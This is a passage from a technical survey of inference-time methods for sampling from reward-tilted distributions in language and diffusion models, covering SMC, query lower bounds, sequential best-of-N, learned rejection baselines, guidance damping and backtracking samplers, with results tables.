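| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 75.6 | 78.7 | 87.8 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 34.9 | 32.3 | 38.4 | 35.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 75.8 | 75.6 | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 60.4 | 75.0 | 85.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 40.9 | 38.4 | 42.4 | 39.9 |
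| DeepSeek-Math-7B, MATH500 | 46.4 | 51.6 | 60.4 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, HumanEval | 48.7 | 62.8 | 78.1 | 52.4 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, GPQA | 36.4 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 33.3 |

The fairest comparison is with prefix-only SMC, which uses the same rewards and number of particles. The full method scores 2.6 to 15.3 points higher. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues attribute this gain to lookahead, but the full method also redraws blocks, and they did not test redrawing without lookahead. The lead over power sampling and GRPO on HumanEval is weaker evidence, because the reward there comes from running unit tests on the code while the model is writing it. On GPQA with DeepSeek-Math-7B, plain low-temperature sampling scored 43.0 percent, slightly more than the full method.

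Extra computation alone does not explain the gain. On 82 HumanEval problems, prefix-only SMC stopped improving at about 73 percent with 16 particles. The full method kept improving up to 128 particles and reached 94 percent at about 144,000 tokens per problem.

SMC can do worse with a trained lookahead score than without one. Wang and colleagues tested SMC with 32 particles on a dance generator, using a reward for repeating the movements of two sections earlier. The generator alone scored 0.718, and drawing one of 32 complete dances with probability proportional to its weight scored 0.895. SMC scored 0.924 using the reward received so far, but only 0.871 using a trained prediction of the future reward. They find that lookahead helps to the extent that differences in future reward among the particles of a single run are predictable. A network can predict rewards well overall by recognising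 which inputs are easy, but this does not help SMC choose between particles that all continue the same input.

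## Can a method that adapts as it generates need fewer queries?

VGB and the particle methods both need on the order of H² queries when scores are within a constant factor of the true values. Hayes and Sinclair asked in 2010 whether another algorithm could use fewer. The lower bound of Golowich and colleagues shows that, up to logarithmic factors, no algorithm can unless it is given a limited set of candidates that contains the target. The bound holds no matter how the algorithm uses the answers to its earlier queries.

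In their model, a query names a prefix and returns an estimate of the target's probability of that prefix,

q̂(y_{1:h}) = π_ref(y_{1:h}) · V̂(y_{1:h})/Z.

The estimate is within a factor R = 1 + ε_V of π*(y_{1:h}) for every prefix y_{1:h} and exact for finished responses. Only queries count, so the method can do any amount of computation between them.

### Targets that hide one digit

The lower bound uses strings of zeros and ones and estimates within a factor of 2.25 of the truth. Every target in the hard family gives one of the two possible first digits a probability of about 0.6. An algorithm whose output is within total variation distance 1/16 of the target must return that digit more than half the time, so it has to identify the digit. The estimates for the two first digits are equal, so the algorithm has to use estimates from further down the tree.

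The rest of the string consists of blocks of about 4 · log₂ H digits. The first half of a block is a free choice, and the second half is a password, the single secret continuation of that choice that has positive probability. At the end of the block, the estimate gets a bonus factor of 1.5 for some free choices. After the favoured first digit, exactly half of the free choices earn the bonus. After the other digit, a fraction ε of the choices lose their bonus, which leaves a share of 1/2 − ε, with ε of order (log H)/H. Once a path has made one of the choices that lost their bonus, its later blocks follow the same rule as the favoured side.

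A complete string passes through so many blocks that it almost certainly loses one bonus, which lowers the disfavoured branch's probability by a factor of about 1.5. No path loses more than one bonus, so the estimates stay within a constant factor of the true values.

Finding the favoured digit therefore means telling a fair coin from one that comes up heads with probability 1/2 − ε. This takes about 1/ε² tosses, which is of order H²/log² H. The passwords stop the algorithm from learning many tosses at once by querying a deep prefix, because a guess at an unseen password is right only about once in H² attempts. The algorithm has to work down from shorter prefixes, and it learns at most about one toss per query.

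The logarithms matter at realistic lengths. For H = 1,000,000, the ε in the proof is about 0.0007 and 1/ε² is about 1.9 million, less than twice the million queries that some problems require even with exact scores. The theorem shows how the number of queries grows with length, but it gives little information about how many a response of a few thousand tokens needs.

A second theorem allows a larger error, with KL(π* ‖ π̂) up to K. Its hard problem consists of independent copies of the first theorem's hard problem placed end to end, with the number of copies proportional to K. If the total divergence is at most K, at least one copy must have a small divergence, and the algorithm must have found that copy's hidden digit. Each copy has length of order H/K, so this takes about (H/K)² queries, up to logarithms, which is nearly quadratic in H for constant K.

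Golowich and colleagues prove a weaker theorem than they describe. They say this result shows that fewer than quadratically many queries cannot bring the divergence below linear growth in H, but at K = √H, for example, the theorem shows only that about H queries are needed. For a small alphabet, step-by-step sampling already keeps the divergence to linear growth with on the order of H queries. How many queries it takes to reach a divergence between constant and linear remains largely open.

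### Crossing candidates off a list

In practice, test-time training means updating a model's weights while it works on a problem. The mathematics system AlphaProof did this with reinforcement learning when it reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Any benefit must come from the structure of the network, which makes some targets easier to learn than others. Golowich and colleagues replace this structure with a known list ℱ of possible targets that includes the true one. The algorithm can compute every candidate's probabilities without a query. It "trains" by discarding candidates that conflict with the answers so far, without changing any weights.

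Suppose that in the three-letter problem the algorithm is given a list of three candidate rules, each forbidding a different single letter. Querying the one-letter prefixes a, b and c identifies the forbidden letter, because only its estimate is zero. The algorithm can then generate the whole string without further queries. Without the list, it has to keep checking letters until the end.

For a general list, a simple version of the algorithm works as follows:

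1. Average the remaining candidates into one distribution and generate a response from it, token by token.
2. Before adding each token, query every possible next prefix. If an estimate is at least 2R times the average's probability, stop and discard all candidates that give this prefix less than 1/R times the estimate.
3. Start again with the shorter list. When runs almost never stop early, accept or reject finished responses by ordinary rejection sampling.

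The true target always stays on the list, since the estimate is within a factor R of it. Every candidate that remains gives the prefix at least twice the average probability, which at most half of the candidates can do. Each stop at least halves the list, so there are at most log₂|ℱ| stops. Reaching an error of δ takes about H · log|ℱ|/δ queries in total, ignoring the alphabet size, R and other logarithmic factors.

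The full algorithm improves on this by continuing from the prefix where it stopped. It also drops partial responses early when their estimates fall far below the average's probability. It maintains a population of partial responses, much as SMC does, and shrinks the list as it extends them. Each halving changes the total weight of the population by a random amount of bounded size and mean zero. Such changes partly cancel, so log|ℱ| of them shift the total by only about √log|ℱ|, and a population of roughly that size can absorb the shift. With an alphabet of A letters, the number of queries is at most of order

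A · H · R¹² · √log|ℱ|,

times logarithmic factors in 1/δ, R and log|ℱ|. The factor R¹² is about 3 for scores within 10 percent of the truth and 4,096 for scores within a factor of 2.

For a fixed A and R, this bound is lower than H² when √log|ℱ| is well below H. For example, a list of e^H candidates takes about H^{1.5} queries. Lists of neural networks are much longer. A network with 10 million weights of 16 bits each can represent up to 2^{160,000,000} functions, which makes √log|ℱ| about 10,500. By this bound, knowing the architecture would save queries only for responses longer than that. Golowich and colleagues propose looking for finer measures of complexity than the number of candidates, which might give better results. Their algorithm also has to go through the whole list, so it is not practical, but it shows what is possible with few queries. It is also an open question whether the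 algorithm can work with scores that are accurate only on average.

### Short lists can still be expensive

A short list of candidate targets does not guarantee that few queries will be enough. Golowich and colleagues prove that for every S ≥ 2 there is a list of at most S targets on which any algorithm needs on the order of min(S, H) queries to get within 1/16 of the target.

In the construction for S up to H, candidate i returns the all-ones string half the time and i ones followed by zeros the other half. With exact values, binary search finds i in about log₂ S queries, because a prefix of t ones has probability 1 if t ≤ i and 1/2 if t is larger. Now let the estimate be 1/2 for every prefix of either string and 0 elsewhere. This estimate is never wrong by more than a factor of 2, but it is the same for every prefix of ones, so binary search no longer works. A query that leaves the all-ones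 path can confirm or rule out only one candidate, so the algorithm has to try them roughly one by one. For S = 64, it needs about 6 queries with exact values and dozens with these estimates.

When A and R are constant, the upper and lower bounds nearly agree for a list of about H candidates. As the list grows from H to e^{H²} candidates, the lower bound stays near H while the upper bound rises from about H to about H². The nearly quadratic lower bound comes from a much larger family of about e^{H⁴} candidates, so exactly how much prior knowledge helps is unknown for lists between these sizes.

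### Feeding good responses back to the model

An algorithm can also learn from complete responses. The bound for independent draws assumes that every draw is conditioned on the prompt x alone. If the algorithm adds earlier responses to the context, the next draw comes from π_ref(· | h), where h is the prompt plus those responses. Good responses may be much more likely under this distribution than under π_ref(· | x).

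Yu, Di and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute*, analyse this with a model of pretraining. They assume that the training text is a mixture of several styles, each with its own distribution over responses, and that all responses in one training sequence share a style. An ideal model trained on such text infers the style from its context, so

π_ref(y | h) = Σ_s P(s | h) · π_s(y | x),

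where π_s is the distribution of style s and P(s | h) its probability given the context. Showing the model good responses raises the weight of the style that tends to produce them.

This gain is limited. Let y* be the best response, and let π_best be the response distribution under the style that produces y* most often. The probability of y* in any context is a weighted average of its probabilities under each style, so it cannot exceed π_best(y* | x). If only y* has a high reward, every method that returns one of its draws therefore needs on the order of 1/π_best(y* | x) draws, even if it chooses each context using all earlier rewards. Independent draws need about 1/π_ref(y* | x), which is larger by a factor of at most 1/p_best, where p_best is the share of the best style in the training text. Sequential drawing can reduce the number of draws by up to a factor of 100 if that share is one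 percent, but by no more than a factor of 2 if it is one half.

Reward-filtered sequential best-of-N adds a response to the context only if its reward passes a threshold. After N draws, it returns the response with the highest reward. The version with the main guarantee generates from the prompt alone until enough responses have passed the threshold, then adds them to the context.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The reward is exact, and one response has the top reward of 1. Each response that passes the threshold must be at least e^Δ times as likely under the best style as under any other. The comparator π_c may return only responses that pass, and the target error ε must be smaller than the gap between the threshold and 1. For a policy π, let M be the smallest number for which Σ_y max(0, π_c(y) − M · π(y)) is at most ε. Write M_ref for this number when π is the base policy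 and M_best when π is the best style. If a base draw passes the threshold with probability p_pass, then collecting enough good examples takes about

N₀ = log(1/(ε · p_best))/(Δ · p_pass)

draws. When M_ref is at most N₀, the problem is easy and the method needs about M_ref draws, as many as best-of-N. For harder problems, Yu and colleagues prove that the regret is at most 4ε after about

M_best + √(N₀ · (M_ref − M_best))

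draws, up to powers of log(1/ε).

Suppose the best style makes up 1 percent of the text and returns y* once in 10,000 responses, and 10 percent of its responses pass. Every other style gives each passing response one hundredth of the probability that the best style gives it. For ε = 0.01, two passing examples are enough to raise the model's probability for the best style to 99 percent, and finding them takes about 1,000 draws. Leaving out logarithmic factors, independent draws need about 500,000 and the formula gives about 32,000. The square root in the formula comes from a loose averaging step in the proof. Counting only the draws made after the examples are in place gives N₀ + M_best, or about 11,000.

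In this model, examples only reveal a style. A real model might also fix an error in an earlier answer or copy it, and the theory covers neither case. If the assumption about passing responses fails, the loop can reinforce the wrong style, and Yu and colleagues warn that this may lead to reward hacking. The method also aims for a high reward, not for the tilted distribution π*. It does not weight each response by π_ref(y | x) · τ(y)/π_ref(y | h), which would be necessary to undo the effect of the context and sample from π*.

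The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Qwen3-0.6B-Thinking, on MATH500, the 198 GPQA questions and three sets of 30 to 40 competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025). An 8-billion-parameter reward model scored each finished answer. The context held up to three answers, the latest that had passed, and the algorithm used them from the start, without the waiting period in the main theorem.

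Filtering gave higher accuracy than best-of-N for both models. As the number of draws increased, the gap held or grew on MATH500 and AIME 2024 but gradually closed on the other three benchmarks. Feeding back all answers without a filter was less stable. With 128 draws on MATH500, it did slightly worse than best-of-N on the three easier levels and clearly better on the two harder ones. Filtering did better than both at every level. These results partly fit the theory, which predicts a benefit only on hard problems. The competition sets are small, and reading earlier answers adds some computation to every draw.

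Accuracy changed little for thresholds between 0.93 and 0.97, but fell noticeably at 0.90 and 0.99. Replacing the threshold with "the best three so far" also lowered accuracy, especially with few draws. On a hard problem, the best three may all be wrong. With a second reward model, which judged only the outcome, filtering still performed best, but its accuracy fell slightly at large N, which Yu and colleagues suspect was due to over-optimisation.

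### Learning when to accept a step

Step-by-step rejection sampling can waste queries even when its value estimates are exact. It decides whether to accept a token by comparing V̂(y_{1:h}) with an upper bound. Suppose the bound is fixed at 1 in the three-letter problem with H = 100. The true value after a good first letter is (2/3)^99, so the sampler would draw about 4 · 10^17 letters on average before accepting one. With a bound of (2/3)^99 at that position, it would accept every a or b it drew.

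Madhow and colleagues learn such bounds from data. Their Learnable Chernoff Baselines give each prefix its own bound b(y_{1:h−1}), and the sampler accepts the next step with probability

min(1, V̂(y_{1:h})/b(y_{1:h−1})).

A low baseline saves queries but makes the highest-scoring steps too rare. The user sets δ, the maximum allowed probability that a step from the base policy scores above the baseline. The method learns the baseline once, before sampling, so only the acceptance rule changes from prefix to prefix during generation.

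The training starts from a function b₀ that predicts the score of the next step. With u = log V̂(y_{1:h}) − log b₀(y_{1:h−1}), Chernoff's inequality bounds the chance that u exceeds a margin t by e^{−λt} · E[e^{λu}] for any λ > 0. Choosing t to make this equal to δ gives the baseline b = b₀ · e^t. The algorithm then picks b₀ and λ ≥ 2 to minimise

J_h = (log E[e^{λu}] + log E[e^{−λu}] + 2 · log(1/δ))/λ.

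J_h is small when the prefix predicts the next score well. To train the baseline for step h, the sampler generates prefixes using the baselines it has already learned for earlier steps, so that each baseline fits the prefixes it will be used on.

Let π̂ be the resulting output distribution and π_V̂ the one that exact rejection with the same scores would give. If at most a share c of the base policy's next steps exceeds the baseline after any prefix, then

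TV(π̂, π_V̂) ≤ (2δ/(1 − c)²) · Σ_h e^{J_h + 2ε₀},

where J_h is at its minimum and ε₀ is the statistical error from training. When log V̂ varies after each prefix like a normal variable with standard deviation at most σ, J_h is at most 2σ · √(2 · log(1/δ)) for small δ. With 100 steps, σ = 0.1, c = 1/2 and δ = 10^{−5}, and leaving out ε₀, the distance is at most 0.021 and each step takes at most about ten draws on average.

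Madhow and colleagues separately bound the distance from π_V̂ to the true target. If log τ lies between −B and B, the distance is at most (e^{2B}/2) times the square root of the summed mean squared errors of log V̂ under the base policy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 11,000 even after shifting the rewards so that B = 5. This agrees with the earlier counterexample, in which a tiny average error in the log-values left out half of the target.

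The experiments used diffusion models, which refine a whole sample over many steps instead of writing it from left to right. The experiments measured computation as a multiple of the amount needed for one ordinary generation.

The first test used a two-dimensional mixture of two normal distributions and rewarded a region that the base model reaches about once in 1,000 draws. Rejection sampling used 69 times the computation of one generation with a fixed bound, but only 5.5 times with learned baselines. Best-of-N needed about seven times as much computation as the learned baselines for a similar result. Both rejection methods missed the true target because of errors in V̂, but taking the best of three outputs brought the learned method close to it.

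In the second test, the 8-billion-parameter language model LLaDA wrote a three-sentence story whose sentences had to begin with A, B and C. Each correct letter earned a reward of 1/3. The baselines used δ = 0.5.

| Method | Average reward | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 0.766 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.893 | 2.00 |
| Fixed bound, β = 0.3 | 0.863 | 1.98 |
| Learned baseline, β = 0.3 | 0.885 | 1.21 |
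| Fixed bound, β = 0.1 | 0.923 | 12.60 |
| Learned baseline, β = 0.1 | 0.917 | 1.59 |

The learned baselines came close to or exceeded the reward of best-of-2 with 20 to 40 percent less computation, and at β = 0.1 they matched the fixed bound with about an eighth of the computation. These results have no useful accuracy guarantee, because at δ = 0.5 the bound on the total variation distance is above 1. Similar average rewards also don't show that two methods sample from the same distribution.

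In a third test, the task was to write polite but firm refusals, which a reward model scored. Madhow and colleagues trained the scores on 410 prompts and tested on 102 others. At equal computation, the learned baselines gave higher rewards than best-of-N on the new prompts. None of these comparisons includes the computation used to train V̂, which in this test was a network of about 82 million parameters, so the method saves computation overall only for users who generate enough responses to offset the training.

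## Do the same limits hold for diffusion models?

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps, each of which refines the whole output, such as an image. Developers train it by adding noise to real examples and teaching a network to remove the noise. Mixing an output y with standard normal noise z at noise level σ gives y_σ = √(1 − σ²) · y + σ · z, and π_σ is the distribution of these noisy outputs under the base policy. The network learns the score ∇log π_σ, the direction in which the log-probability of a noisy output rises fastest. Each denoising step uses this score.

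A tilt changes every step, much as it changes next-token probabilities. The value V*(y_σ) is the average tilt of the finished outputs that the base policy could produce from y_σ. The noisy version of the tilted distribution is π_σ · V*/Z, and the gradient of its logarithm is

∇log π*_σ(y_σ) = ∇log π_σ(y_σ) + ∇log V*(y_σ).

The correction is therefore the gradient of the log-value. As with text, computing V* generally means averaging over all possible completions.

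### Linear tilts

Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *Steering diffusion models with quadratic rewards*, give an exact formula for one case. Let β = 1 and let the reward be a linear function of the output, as the brightness of an image is of its pixel values. The tilt is then exp(θ · y) for a fixed vector θ. Multiplying a normal density by this exponential only moves its centre, which leads to

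∇log π*_σ(y_σ) = θ/a + ∇log π_σ(y_σ + (σ²/a) · θ), with a = √(1 − σ²).

The sampler evaluates the base model's score at a shifted point and adds a constant vector. It needs no rollouts, and each step takes about as much compute as before.

Suppose the base policy is a standard normal distribution in one dimension. Multiplying e^{−y²/2} by e^{θy} gives e^{−(y−θ)²/2} up to a constant, so the tilt moves the mean from 0 to θ and leaves the variance at 1. Noisy outputs are also standard normal under the base policy, so their score is −y_σ. The formula changes this score to aθ − y_σ, so the correction is aθ for every y_σ and approaches θ as the noise disappears.

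For θ = 10, the KL divergence between target and base is 50, so reweighting complete draws would take on the order of e^50, or 5 · 10^21, of them. The running time that Moitra and colleagues prove for linear tilts does not depend on θ at all. It is polynomial in the dimension, the accuracy and the size of the region that contains the outputs. (Their theorem assumes a bounded region, so the normal distribution illustrates only the formula.)

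The sampler avoids the coverage limit because the theorem assumes exact scores at every point and noise level. In the example, the formula uses the score around θ/a, at least ten standard deviations from the base policy's mean, where a network would have had almost no training data. Moitra and colleagues leave open how score errors affect the sampler, so poor coverage may well still limit it through the network's errors when it extrapolates.

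### Which rewards allow efficient sampling

Linear tilts can serve as building blocks for other rewards. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, use them for convex rewards that depend on only k directions of the output, where k is much smaller than the full dimension. Their algorithm has four steps:

1. Cover the k-dimensional region with m points and take the tangent plane to the reward at each.
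2. Add up the exponentials of these planes. Each term is a linear tilt, so the sum defines a mixture of linear tilts.
3. Pick one linear tilt with the right probability, which requires estimating its normalising constant, and sample from it.
4. Accept the sample with a probability that corrects the difference between the mixture and the target.

If the points are close enough together, the acceptance probability is at least 1/(e · m). If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance and the region has radius R, then m is at most (1 + 4LR)^k. For L = 1 and R = 10, this bound is 41 points in one direction and about 116 million in five. The amount of computation grows exponentially with k and polynomially with the full dimension. A convex quadratic reward needs no tangent planes, because its exponential is an exact average of linear tilts with normally distributed θ.

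The same construction cannot produce a concave reward, since the logarithm of a sum of such exponentials is always convex. Moitra and colleagues prove that sampling can be intractable even for a concave reward that depends on a single direction. Their proof uses the partition problem, the problem of deciding whether d given whole numbers can each be given a plus or minus sign so that they sum to zero. The base policy picks the signs at random, and the reward is −(d + 5) times the square of the sum. A choice of signs with sum zero has tilt 1, while any other has tilt at most e^{−(d+5)}. If there is a solution, solutions make up at least 200/201 of the target, so a good sampler would find one. An efficient sampler for all such rewards would therefore give efficient randomised algorithms for every problem in NP, which most complexity theorists consider very unlikely.

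Unlike the earlier query bounds, this limit is on computing time, and it holds even though the algorithm knows the formula for the reward and the exact scores. The partition problem is hard only for numbers with many digits, so the proof needs exponentially large coefficients. It does not rule out an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the coefficients, though Moitra and colleagues think one is unlikely to exist.

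Changing the penalty changes which rewards are hard to optimise. The Wasserstein distance measures how far outputs must move to turn one distribution into another. When the penalty is proportional to the square of this distance, the best policy moves each base sample y to the point y′ that maximises r(y′) − λ · ‖y′ − y‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a concave reward, finding y′ is a standard convex optimisation problem.

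| Reward | KL penalty | Squared Wasserstein penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, few directions | Efficient | Efficient |
| Convex, many directions | Can be hard | Can be hard |
| Concave | Can be hard, even with one direction | Efficient |

The hardness proof in the last column limits the distance instead of penalizing it. When there are only a few directions, "efficient" still means a running time exponential in their number, k.

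The Wasserstein penalty defines a different target distribution, so it does not offer a way to sample the tilted one with less compute. In an example from the paper, the base policy has two equal peaks, at −2 and 2, and the reward is −0.15 · (y − 2)². With β = 1, the tilt keeps both peaks and puts 89 percent of the probability near the right one. With λ = 0.15, the Wasserstein solution maps y to 1 + y/2, which moves the left peak to 0, where the base density is only about 3 percent of its maximum. This may not suit a user who wants outputs that are plausible under the base policy.

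### Why reward guidance overshoots

For most rewards, practitioners estimate the correction by sampling k finished outputs from a noisy state, averaging their tilts and taking the gradient of the logarithm of that average. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) shows that this reward guidance is too strong when k is small, even if the reward is exact, because it takes the logarithm of a noisy average. With k = 1, the logarithm cancels the exponential in the tilt, so the estimate follows the average reward of the finished outputs instead of the logarithm of their average tilt.

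The Gaussian case shows the size of the error. Let the reward be −(y − c)², and suppose that, given the noisy state, the finished output is normal with mean m and variance s_t². Up to constants, the exact log-value is

−(m − c)²/(β + 2s_t²),

while the one-sample estimate follows

−(m − c)²/β.

Early in generation, s_t² is large because later steps can still lead to many different outputs, so the exact correction is weak. The correction from the one-sample estimate is at full strength from the start.

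The table applies their formulas to a base policy with mean 0 and variance 0.5, with c = 2.5 and β = 1/3.

| | Base policy | Tilted distribution | One-sample guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 1.88 | 3.07 |
| Standard deviation | 0.71 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Expected reward | −6.75 | −0.52 | −0.35 |
| KL divergence from the base | 0 | 3.8 | 10.5 |

Guidance overshoots 2.5, where the reward is highest, and loses most of the variety. It gains 0.16 in reward over the tilted distribution, but the additional divergence adds a penalty of 2.2 at β = 1/3. Reward hacking can occur here even if the reward model has no flaws.

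The benefit of drawing more samples at each step grows slowly. Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that going from one sample per step to k moves the final outputs by at most a constant times √log k. Doubling this bound from its value at k = 8 takes 4,096 samples per step.

Their remedy follows from the two formulas: replace β by β + 2s_t² at each step. They call this reward damping. If t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished output, and the base policy has variance s², then

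s_t² = s² · (1 − t)²/((1 − t)² + t² · s²).

In the example, guidance starts at a quarter of its usual strength and reaches full strength at the end. The schedule is exact for a Gaussian with equal variance in all directions and takes no extra computation. For other models, the user has to tune s.

On a mixture of two Gaussians, damping with one sample corrected the collapse better than eight samples did. Dandapanthula and Boffi also tested damping on FLUX.1, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. When the reward was brightness in one corner, ordinary guidance removed a welder from the picture, but damping did not. When the reward was blueness, ordinary guidance washed out a fox's orange fur, and damping preserved it. These examples fit the theory, but nobody knows the exact tilted distribution for such a model, so the images cannot show how closely damping approaches it.

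Damping does not help guidance choose between distant groups of outputs. Suppose the base policy has equal peaks on either side of zero, and the reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones. The reward's gradient is zero at almost every sample, so guidance has no effect for any finite k. Its samples are positive half the time, whereas samples from the tilted distribution are positive with probability 1/(1 + e^{−R/β}).

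Running guidance n times and keeping the best output raises the success rate to 1 − 2^{−n}. This explains why best-of-n often improves guided generation, but the output is still not a sample from π*. At R/β = 3, the target rate is 95.3 percent. Five runs exceed it at 96.9 percent, and more runs move the rate further from the target.

### Training on reweighted samples

Another approach avoids value gradients by training a new diffusion model for the tilted distribution. Mandal and colleagues take N base samples, weight each by its tilt, and train on the weighted set. They train once per tilt, and each new output then requires only one ordinary generation.

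Their analysis has two parts. The first bounds how far the weighted samples are from the target. If the function in the exponent of the tilt is bounded and outputs have dimension d > 2, the expected Wasserstein distance (here the average distance moved) is at most of order

B · N^{−1/d} + N^{−1/2},

where B grows exponentially with the strength of the tilt and the target's tails satisfy a mild condition. In 50 dimensions, halving the first term takes 2^50, or about 10^15, times as many samples.

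The second part shows how this error affects the trained network. If the bound above is at most δ and the network fits the weighted samples well, the total variation distance between the generated outputs and the target is of order δ + √δ. The result also requires the score error to vary smoothly, the outputs to be bounded, and the other errors of diffusion sampling to be small. Mandal and colleagues prove no lower bound for the whole procedure and expect that a better analysis could remove the exponential dependence on the tilt. However, the network cannot learn about rare outputs from the weighted set if the N draws missed them.

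In a 50-dimensional test, the trained model did about as well as the reweighted samples and better than two guidance methods. The tilt was linear, so the shifted-score formula would have given the correction directly from a diffusion model of the base distribution, but the comparison did not include this method.

### Backtracking by adding noise

*Imperfect Verifiers, Exact Targets* (Jeon and Tao, 2026) adapts VGB to continuous outputs. Its sampler, CS-VGB, moves between H + 1 noise levels, removing noise where VGB would add a token and adding noise where VGB would delete one.

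Let x_j be the state at level j, with x_0 = y the clean output. The sampler favours moves between neighbouring states in proportion to

P_ref(x_j, x_{j−1}) · √(V̂(x_j) · V̂(x_{j−1})),

where P_ref is the joint distribution of the two states under the base model. For the last step to a clean output, the true tilt τ(y) replaces the square root. Summing over all noisy neighbours of y then gives π_ref(y) · τ(y), so, as in VGB, the walk's long-run distribution at the clean level is exactly π*, and errors in V̂ at noisy levels change only how fast it gets there.

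This result requires the two kinds of move to reverse each other exactly. Text always meets this condition because deleting the last token undoes adding it, but a trained denoising step may not exactly reverse the noising step. Jeon and Tao prove that any such mismatch can bias the long-run distribution, and that the bias does not shrink to zero with more moves but does as the mismatch goes to zero.

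The theorem also bounds the number of moves. With the tilt scaled to lie between τ_min > 0 and 1, the sampler needs on the order of H²/τ_min moves, up to logarithms, if V̂ is accurate and the noisiest level keeps no information about the clean output. Inaccurate values multiply this by at most 1/(τ_min · v_min²), where v_min is the lowest value estimate. For rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, 1/τ_min is about 22,000, which is also the worst-case number of complete outputs that rejection sampling needs. The theorem therefore shows that inaccurate values do not ruin the result, but it does not guarantee that the method is faster than rejection sampling. VGB's guarantee for text has no 1/τ_min factor.

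In practice, the sampler compares small pools of candidate moves, and drawing a fresh pool each time would introduce a bias. Jeon and Tao remove this bias by making the state the walk has just left one of the candidates in the pool for the opposite direction. In a two-dimensional test with four candidates per pool, this cut the Wasserstein distance from the target from 2.26 to 0.88.

In the same kind of test, wrong values slow the walk. With badly distorted values, the distance was 2.78 after 512 visits to the clean level and fell to 1.07 after 32,768, close to the 1.00 reached with exact values. Sequential Monte Carlo and ordinary guidance kept the wrong proportions between groups of outputs.

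For images and robot planning, Jeon and Tao used a version of backtracking search that lacks the guarantee. On 100 image prompts, it reached a reward of 45.5 after 4,104 network evaluations, while one-way guidance reached 44.9 after 23,959. At about 65,000 evaluations, backtracking scored 52.0 and one-way guidance 45.7, and backtracking also did better on a separate measure of agreement with the prompt. In planning collision-free paths for several robots, backtracking succeeded 84.8 percent of the time at the largest budget, compared with 71.2 percent for the best alternative. At small budgets, two other search methods did better.

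### Backtracking by masking tokens

Masked diffusion models generate text or other sequences by starting with every position hidden and filling them in any order. In *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, Jeon, Vuong and Tao (2026) let the walk hide any filled position again, so it can correct an early mistake directly, whereas VGB must first delete everything after the mistake.

Using VGB's weights unchanged would make this walk exponentially slow. In a sequence of 100 positions, there are about 10^29 ways to choose which 50 are filled but only one way to choose all 100, so the walk would spend nearly all its time among half-finished sequences. Jeon and colleagues divide the weights by a factor that gives every level the same total weight when the values are exact.

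If V̂ has global error at most ε_V and equals the true tilt on finished sequences, the walk comes close to π* on complete sequences after about H² · (1 + ε_V)⁴ moves, up to logarithmic factors, as VGB does. This version chooses at random which filled position to hide. Making the walk prefer removals that raise the estimated value works better in practice but weakens the guarantee. One strength of this preference multiplies each weight by the estimated value of the state with more hidden positions. If the estimates range over a factor of 1,000, this raises the proven bound by a factor of a million. The theory also assumes that all the network's predictions come from one joint distribution, which training does not ensure.

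When ε_V is of order 1/H, reaching a complete sequence takes on the order of H moves with momentum, compared with H² without it. The table gives success rates in percent, with budgets matched to best-of-16. Success means a solved grid for Sudoku, a score above the base model's 95th percentile for molecules and DNA, and a close match to a required structure for proteins.

| Method | Sudoku | Molecules | DNA | Proteins |
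|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 92.9 | 3.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |
| Best-of-16 | 99.3 | 41.0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Value guidance without backtracking | 86.9 | 39.1 | 5.8 | 15.0 |
| Backtracking | 92.0 | 61.3 | 41.1 | 62.0 |
| Backtracking with momentum | 100.0 | 90.6 | 70.5 | 82.0 |

On three of the four tasks, plain backtracking did worse than best-of-16, but backtracking with momentum did better. Value guidance alone did worse than the base policy on Sudoku, where V̂ checked only whether the grid had broken a rule so far.

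Being able to change any position helps most when repairing a finished sequence. Left-to-right VGB repaired 26 percent of strings with mismatched brackets, or 81 percent with momentum, while the masked version repaired 99 percent in an average of about 30 moves. When the masked version started from low-scoring proteins, it reached the required structure 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.0 percent for the best method that started from scratch. For molecules, the gain from editing was only 1.9 percentage points.
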